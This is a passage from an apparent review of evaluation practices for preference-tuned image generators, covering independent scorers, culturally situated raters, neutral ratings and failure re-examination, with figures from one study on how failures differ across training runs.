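Published studies have carried out several of these parts separately:

- **Fresh pictures and independent scorers.** Onoda and colleagues used both in their test of racial variety. *VARD* (2025) trained a generator on HPSv2 and also checked it with other reward models.
- **People from the culture.** SCoFT's participants did this, though for generators tuned without a learned score.
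- **A neutral answer.** *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation about public space, describes tuning Stable Diffusion XL with DPO on criteria that community members had defined. People then compared it with the original on new pairs and could give a neutral answer. The dissertation treats these neutral answers as a possible reason for more discussion or for revising the criteria.
- **Re-examining tuned pictures.** *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* examined 205 failures of a tuned generator. It found two recurring faults, garbled or unrequested text and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style, and added a reward against them.

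That last study also shows why developers should repeat the examination after each change. On 1,000 validation prompts, its first tuned generator clearly lost to the original on 204, and a generator from another training run lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups, so a list of one version's faults would have missed many of the other's.

No known study has combined all six parts for any image generator. Results broken down by culture are especially scarce. Oh and colleagues report them for text scorers but did not train a language model with those scorers to test whether its answers suited each country better.
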